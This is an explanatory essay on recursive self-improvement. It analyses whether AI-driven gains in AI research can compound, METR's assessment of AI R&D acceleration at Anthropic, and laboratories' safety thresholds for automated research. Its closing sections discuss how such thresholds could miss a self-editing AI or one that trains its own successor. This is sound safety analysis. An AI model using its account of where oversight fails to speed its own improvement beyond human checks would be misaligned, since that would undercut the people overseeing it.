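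Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which researchers need a certain number of experiments near the size of the best current model, rather than a certain amount of compute. Suppose the price of compute falls to a quarter while the best model needs twenty times as much. A full-size experiment then costs five times as much. If wages only double, experiments become more expensive relative to people. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which they would do only if people were a poor substitute for experiments. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

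So the same spending records support opposite conclusions, depending on whether a useful experiment must grow with the best model. The records are also poor, because the companies do not publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments the same every year, even in the version of their analysis meant to test whether those experiments matter. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, nine times as much as final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

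The evidence that researchers can replace compute is also weaker than the figure of 2.58 suggests. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, the estimate fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a margin of error that included values below 1.

### Smaller experiments and better use of compute

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also lets researchers run experiments with less compute. If an efficiency gain lets a researcher train a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop can run experiments of that size. But Whitfill and Wu's second version already accounts for this. Laboratories usually use efficiency gains to train a more capable model, so experiments near the size of the best model still need as much compute as before. The savings help only if researchers can learn what they need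 from models that fall further behind the best one over time.

Researchers can sometimes predict large results from small experiments. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But it was predicting how one method would perform at a larger size, which is easier than finding out which of two new methods will work better there. A fixed ability to learn from small experiments also does not change the condition for an explosion. If researchers can always learn from experiments a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many, but that number does not grow as the AI researchers multiply. To change the condition, they would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones.

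AI systems that do research might also get more out of each experiment. Forethought suggests that they could find bugs before a run starts, stop the run as soon as the result is clear, and compare its results with those of every earlier experiment. This is plausible for a very capable AI, since a human team rarely has time to study every run closely. Current agents are not yet this capable. Those that Kirgis and colleagues tested abandoned good ideas after weak experiments and left most of their budgets unspent.

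METR measured how quickly extra AI effort stops helping by having agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers also compete. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain, and the returns on that spending fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only weak evidence that a thousand copies of today's agents would achieve far less than a thousand times as much as one.

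Another way around the shortage is to work on improvements that need little compute, such as scaffolds, prompts and short rounds of extra training. Researchers could also look for methods designed for small training runs. Most known methods work best at large scale, but Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility, in an appendix, that this is because laboratories had growing supplies of chips and no reason to look for anything else. Progress may therefore not always depend on compute as heavily as it has so far. However, changing direction would take time, and nobody knows how good the alternatives are.

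### How long each round takes

Jones's formula treats improvement as continuous, but a laboratory improves its models in rounds. It has to develop better methods, train a new model with them and test it before it has a model that is better at research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that improving in rounds changes what a strong feedback loop can do.

Suppose each model designs a successor whose ability is the square of its own, on a scale where the first model scores 10. The scores are then 10, 100, 10,000, 100 million and so on, and the time needed for each doubling shrinks towards zero. But if every round takes six months, the laboratory completes only 20 rounds in ten years, and the score is still finite. For ability to approach infinity by a fixed date, as the formula predicts when r is above 1, the rounds must keep getting shorter. If the first took two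 years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years.

The time each round of training and testing takes limits how long progress can keep speeding up. In the example with r at 1.2, software efficiency doubles every three months after the first ten doublings. If a round still took six months, each new model would have to be four times as efficient as its predecessor to keep up that pace.

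If software became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could cut its next training run to a third of the length and still have a tenfold gain left for building a better model. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. Ord doubts that rounds of improvement can shrink without limit, and he thinks an explosion would more likely be growth that keeps speeding up but never shoots towards infinity. The two views are compatible over a few years.

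When gains only just compound, long rounds keep growth slow, as in the earlier example where k was 1.1. Burtsev shows that even unlimited researchers could not remove this limit without shortening the rounds. In his basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without making the gains compound. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that a laboratory has passed the threshold for compounding, and one could pass it without anyone noticing.

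Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. In one of his scenarios, the gains never compound, but AI's contribution brings human-level AI forward from 24 years away to about 21. He chose the numbers for illustration, so the dates mean little. Still, someone who believes that r is below 1 should expect AI to speed up AI research somewhat.

### Was the loop strong enough in 2026?

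Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to use data to answer whether the gains would compound. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. They then multiplied three numbers; if the product is above 1, the loop sustains itself.

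1. *The return to research.* Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, and so did research effort, counting both staff and compute. The ratio of the two growth rates is therefore about 1. This is the same quantity as r.
2. *The effect of efficiency on capability.* In past models, each 1% increase in training compute added about 0.065 ECI points. Assuming that better software has the same effect as more compute, this number is 6.5, and a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points.
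3. *The effect of capability on research effort.* This is how much more research a laboratory gets done for each additional ECI point. It has hardly any direct evidence.

With the other two numbers at 1 and 6.5, the third must be above 1/6.5 for the gains to compound, meaning that each point must increase research effort by more than about 15%. A year's progress of about seven points must therefore triple the laboratory's research effort by itself, replacing the growth that has so far come from new staff and chips.

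Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the third number. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so seven points would not quite double research effort. On this estimate, the loop had a little over half the strength it needed.

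The 9% is probably too high. METR found that staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a gain in their productivity raises total research effort by less than that gain, because research also depends on compute. Their true uplift would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold over those 16 points.

Other inputs could reverse the conclusion. The tripling of efficiency comes from a study of the first stage of training up to 2023, and later estimates are higher. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives a range of three- to sixfold a year. If efficiency grew sixfold while research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to just over 9% per point, almost exactly what Cunningham and colleagues estimated. The report also cites an estimate of tenfold growth, which would lower the threshold to about 7% and mean that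 the loop was already sustaining itself.

That calculation is valid only if research effort did not also grow faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If efficiency and effort both grew tenfold a year, the return to research would be 1 again and the threshold would go back to 15%. Outsiders would need both growth rates for the same period to check the calculation, and the laboratories don't publish either rate.

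The return may also have risen recently, which the average of 9% would not show. Suppose the first 11 of the 16 points doubled productivity and the last five doubled it again. The average would still be 9%, but the recent return would be about 15%, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

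An error in the second number would have the opposite effect. Some research suggests that better methods help large training runs more than small ones. If so, efficiency gains would add fewer points when compute stops growing, and past data would make the loop look stronger than it is.

The calculation also leaves out the money a company earns from its products, which matters most for the commercial path. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. In a fuller version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of this economic loop to that of the research loop, and the total has to exceed 1 for the gains to compound. If the research loop contributes about 0.56, as their estimate implies, the economic loop would have to contribute more than 0.44. They have not estimated its strength, and they expect it to work more slowly than the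 research loop. But selling programming tools could make the gains compound even if better software alone could not.

A self-sustaining loop might still improve only some abilities. Agents make the most progress on work that a computer can score, so they might keep getting better at optimising training programs while their ability to choose research problems barely improves. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. A system that improved this way would be a weaker form of seed AI than Good or Yudkowsky had in mind.

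### What this means for a firm that can improve only its scaffold

A toolmaker that rents its model avoids two of these obstacles, because testing a new scaffold takes far less compute than training a model and a round can take hours or days instead of months. But the scaffold is only one part of the system.

Suppose a coding agent uses $100 of compute on a typical job. It spends $50 because the scaffold sends the model irrelevant files and repeats failed steps, and the other $50 because the model needs that much to work out the solution. Halving the waste cuts the cost by 25%, to $75. Halving it again cuts the new cost by 17%, and a third halving cuts it by another 10%. Even a perfect scaffold could only halve the original cost. The agent may keep getting better at rewriting scaffolds, but each rewrite improves the system as a whole by less.

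Gains can compound for a while in the parts of a system that AI can improve, until the parts it cannot improve limit the whole system. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. It fits experiments with self-rewriting agents, such as Weco's, in which different improvers stopped near the same score. A toolmaker can begin another spurt when its supplier releases a new model, so its progress over several years depends largely on the supplier's release schedule.

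A toolmaker could still be part of a larger feedback loop. Burtsev shows that gains can compound across a group of firms even if they would die out in each firm alone. Suppose each unit of improvement at a laboratory leads to 0.7 further units there and 0.4 at a toolmaker, and each unit at the toolmaker leads to 0.7 there and 0.4 at the laboratory. Each unit then leads to 1.1 further units across the two firms, so the gains compound, although 0.7 would be too few to sustain them in either firm alone.

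For the gains to compound, improvements must pass in both directions between the toolmaker and the laboratory whose models it rents. The toolmaker benefits from better models as soon as it can rent them, but a better scaffold helps the laboratory only if its researchers use the toolmaker's product or copy its ideas. If only 0.1 units reached the laboratory, the combined figure would fall from 1.1 to 0.9, and the gains would die out. Frontier laboratories build their own coding agents, so they may well gain little from outside toolmakers.

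## Whether AI is already speeding up AI progress

Estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development depend on figures that the laboratories keep private. In the autumn of 2026, METR researchers saw many of those figures at Anthropic. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI. The researchers were very uncertain about the size of the acceleration, and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

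### What METR saw inside Anthropic

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic supplied test scores for its unreleased models, records of its training compute, measures of how efficient its training had become, staff numbers, code counts, spending on AI agents and the results of its staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though not on the most sensitive topics. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of this material and its remark that two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for the project. METR therefore relied partly on Anthropic's help to interpret the records.

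Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published version, which is a larger problem for readers. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on the missing material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

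METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, but laboratories give it access to their models and let it use them free of charge, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Because METR needs this access, it has some reason to stay on good terms with the laboratories. However, it is unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred. Evidence of accelerating research could attract investors two weeks before the company's shares began trading, but it also strengthened the case for restricting what the company does.

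### How the 1.9-fold figure is calculated

METR's main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. Such an index has to compare models that took different tests. It does this with item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a test is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

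where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

If D is 150 and a is 0.1, models with capabilities of 150, 160, 170 and 180 score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The first ten-point gain in capability raises the score by 23 percentage points, and the last raises it by only 7. A laboratory therefore has to keep adding harder tests as its models improve. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's numbers are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

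To look for acceleration, researchers plot each model's capability against time and fit a line with one bend. The acceleration is the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it. With the bend in October 2025, METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's models had gained about as many points in one year as they used to gain in two.

The result depends on where the bend is placed, especially when few models come after it. In April 2026, Anthropic fitted its index to its models up to Mythos Preview. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times the earlier rate. With the bend at Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, growth rose to 67.4 points a year, more than four times the earlier rate. In that second fit, the steeper line depended almost entirely on how good a single model was.

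By October, METR had more evidence, including scores from three unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says their scores are why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card (a company's description of a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Haiku 5.5. Zvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could still have seen Mythos Preview as a single jump, with progress otherwise at its old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

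Other ways of analysing the test scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica reports, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. One possible reason is that Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow, so part of its later acceleration may have been catching up. METR lists this slow start among the ways it may have overestimated the acceleration. If, to use invented figures, Anthropic used to gain 15 points a year while 20 was normal for the field, its recent rate of 28.5 points would be 1.9 times its own earlier pace but only about 1.4 times the normal one.

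### Could something other than AI explain it?

Anthropic has been buying more chips every year, but that alone would not make the line steeper. Each doubling of training compute adds roughly the same number of points, so compute that grows by the same factor every year produces a straight line. Compute would bend the line upwards only if it started growing by a larger factor. METR checked the company's records and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

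If the old pace was 15.5 points a year, a 1.9-fold acceleration means about 14 extra points. Cunningham and colleagues used a rule that each 1% of extra compute adds 0.065 points. By that rule, training compute would have had to grow about nine times as much in that year as in an earlier one to explain the acceleration. This estimate is rough because the rule comes from Epoch's index rather than Anthropic's, but METR is very unlikely to have missed a change that large.

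A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might also have started the acceleration. But Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast account of the assessment, that METR did not think any of these could explain how long it had lasted. A one-off improvement makes the next model better, but later progress returns to the old pace. To keep up the faster pace for a year, the laboratory needs a continuing supply of extra improvements.

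Some breakthroughs do provide a continuing supply of gains. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to past data and compared how well each predicted results not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The first appeared in 2024, and laboratories were still finding gains from the approach two years later. Reasoning models alone do not explain a bend in October 2025, but they are a reason to doubt that a year-long acceleration must come from AI doing research.

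METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The published argument consists mainly of ruling out other causes, along with interviews and surveys that are consistent with a doubling of the pace. Anthropic removed most of the rest of the argument, so outsiders can't reconstruct the estimate or tell whether 60% would have been as reasonable.

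If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). At the ends of METR's interval, the figure would be 1.4 and 2.4.

This compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace. Measuring AI's effect would require comparing the current pace with how fast Anthropic would be progressing today without AI. If research had become harder and progress would otherwise have slowed to 80% of its old pace, AI has made progress about 2.4 times as fast as it would have been. If new methods would have raised the pace by 20% anyway, AI has made progress only about 1.6 times as fast. Nobody can tell from the test scores which is right, because Anthropic's progress without AI cannot be observed.

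### Twelvefold productivity and twofold progress

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in informal Slack polls. In October, employees using the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because making one person more productive is not the same as making the company faster.

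Even if the answers were accurate, they would be consistent with a twofold acceleration, because experiments take just as long to run on the chips when staff work faster. If an improvement takes 15 days of staff work and 15 days of experiments, staff who work 12 times as fast cut the total from 30 days to about 16, which makes progress 1.85 times as fast.

The dates also differ. The polls describe work with the newest model in October, while the 1.9 figure covers a year in which staff mostly used weaker models. If employees did become twice as productive during the summer, much of the effect would appear only in models that Anthropic had not yet trained.

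Counts of code give another estimate. Anthropic merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, found that if the new lines were as good and as concise as the old ones, standard economic models would imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree. His assumption about code quality is also doubtful, since programmers outside the laboratories who adopted agents changed several times as much code but released only a fifth more software.

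*My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, gives a lower estimate. It says AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of the year and 1.6 by the spring. Gains of that size would be too small to double the pace of research, so if the estimate is right, something else must have caused much of the acceleration in its first months, as METR also believes.

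### What AI still could not do

People remained in charge of the research during this acceleration, and AI mainly assisted them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

METR looked for obstacles that might stop further progress over the next 12 months, including limits on new algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments and data. It found no evidence of a significant obstacle, but it is not confident in this result because its understanding changed several times as more detailed information arrived. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis.

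Handing more tasks to AI can speed up progress for a while even if the return to research, r, is below 1, so a year without obstacles would not show that the gains compound. But METR's finding counts against the prediction that a shortage of compute would prevent any large acceleration. METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. Most of those who worked on the project changed their minds, although some disagreement remained.

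METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again very recently, or if the index has missed improvements that matter in practice. It may also have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, or because the tests favour tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### The dispute over what the scores measure

This last point is Salvaggio's (2026) main criticism in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A test can include only problems that suit its format, and METR does not report which kinds it used. Laboratories also train their models on tasks that a computer can score, so results on such tasks can rise quickly while a model's ability to choose a research problem hardly changes.

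The criticism weakens what others infer from METR's measurement more than the measurement itself, because METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks. But if more training of this kind raised the scores, AI's help with the research explains less of the acceleration. AI may have helped to build and run that training, and only the evidence that Anthropic removed could show how much.

Salvaggio also argues that a system which improves itself without outside direction will behave like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas. He points to the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents kept working on failed approaches instead of starting again. His argument is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory could do without its researchers now. It is a weaker reason to doubt the acceleration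 that METR measured, because Anthropic's researchers still supplied ideas and stopped unpromising work.

The technology writer Ramez Naam raised a related doubt in September in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, where he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If a laboratory's models keep improving on tests but not on its researchers' actual problems, a test-based index will exaggerate how close the laboratory is to automating research. OpenAI's results cannot refute a measurement made at Anthropic, but they are a reason to ask whether faster progress on tests means faster progress in research.

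Zvi was mainly surprised that other people were surprised. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR published. He notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The estimates rose from at least 1.5 in September to 1.7 in the Haiku card and 1.9 in METR's assessment. At least the last increase came from adding models, so the sequence does not show that progress sped up over those weeks.

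Other readers drew stronger conclusions. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation index and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Salvaggio quotes, predicted that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of months away. METR found that AI was speeding up researchers' work but did not estimate how long AI would take to acquire their judgement, so its assessment does not support a date as early as Patel's.

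In the statement that ETV Bharat published, McCandlish accepted much of the assessment. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though he thought the size of the effect was hard to estimate precisely. He defended the cuts, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. He also accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Zvi would have liked fewer cuts and thinks Congress should demand the full report. McCandlish's argument is reasonable for particular research methods but weaker for METR's reasons for choosing 80%, some of which Anthropic could perhaps have summarised without revealing a method.

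He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. It would include where the company stood under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it should have as its models become more capable.

### Warning thresholds for AI-driven research

That policy sets a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic reaches when AI speeds up progress enough to fit two years of it into one. Rodriguez explains that by then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. At that pace, dangerous abilities could arrive before the company had finished testing for them.

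METR had already disagreed with Anthropic about how to judge this risk. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". More importantly, Anthropic had argued mainly that its model could not automate research, and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before automating it. The 2026 acceleration, with people still directing the work, is an example of this.

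In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR reviewed the report with access to a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report generally understated the acceleration, according to KSL.

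METR's two conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. METR's central estimates, an acceleration of 1.9 times with 80% attributed to AI, are also close to the threshold. They fall short of a doubling caused by AI, but the upper part of METR's range exceeds it. A comparison with a world without AI could place Anthropic on either side of the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and the policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed it.

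Anthropic first wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Within days, on 10 November, it amended the document to say it had determined that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current models. A day before the amendment, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had given Anthropic's judgment that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

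Anthropic had a good reason not to wait for proof. If its models normally gain 15.5 points a year, speeding up by a factor of 1.9 adds only about 3.5 points in the first three months. A single model can easily score that far above or below the trend line, so the change would be hard to see until several more models had appeared, and by then the company would have been past the threshold for months.

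Other laboratories have set different thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined its highest level of self-improvement as either an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist or a generational model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company could therefore double its speed and remain well below OpenAI's speed condition. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had separate levels for faster AI progress and for automation. The automation level required an AI that could do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

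Anthropic's threshold detects seed AI only if the term is defined most loosely, as a human-AI team that keeps improving its own tools. It would not detect a program that edits itself, since the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code for two weeks without changing any laboratory's pace. It could also miss an AI that builds its successor. If a model designed and trained its successor alone but took as long as Anthropic's researchers used to, the measured acceleration would be 1. OpenAI's superhuman researcher threshold and Google DeepMind's automation level come much closer to detecting that kind of AI, because they are based on what the AI can do without people.
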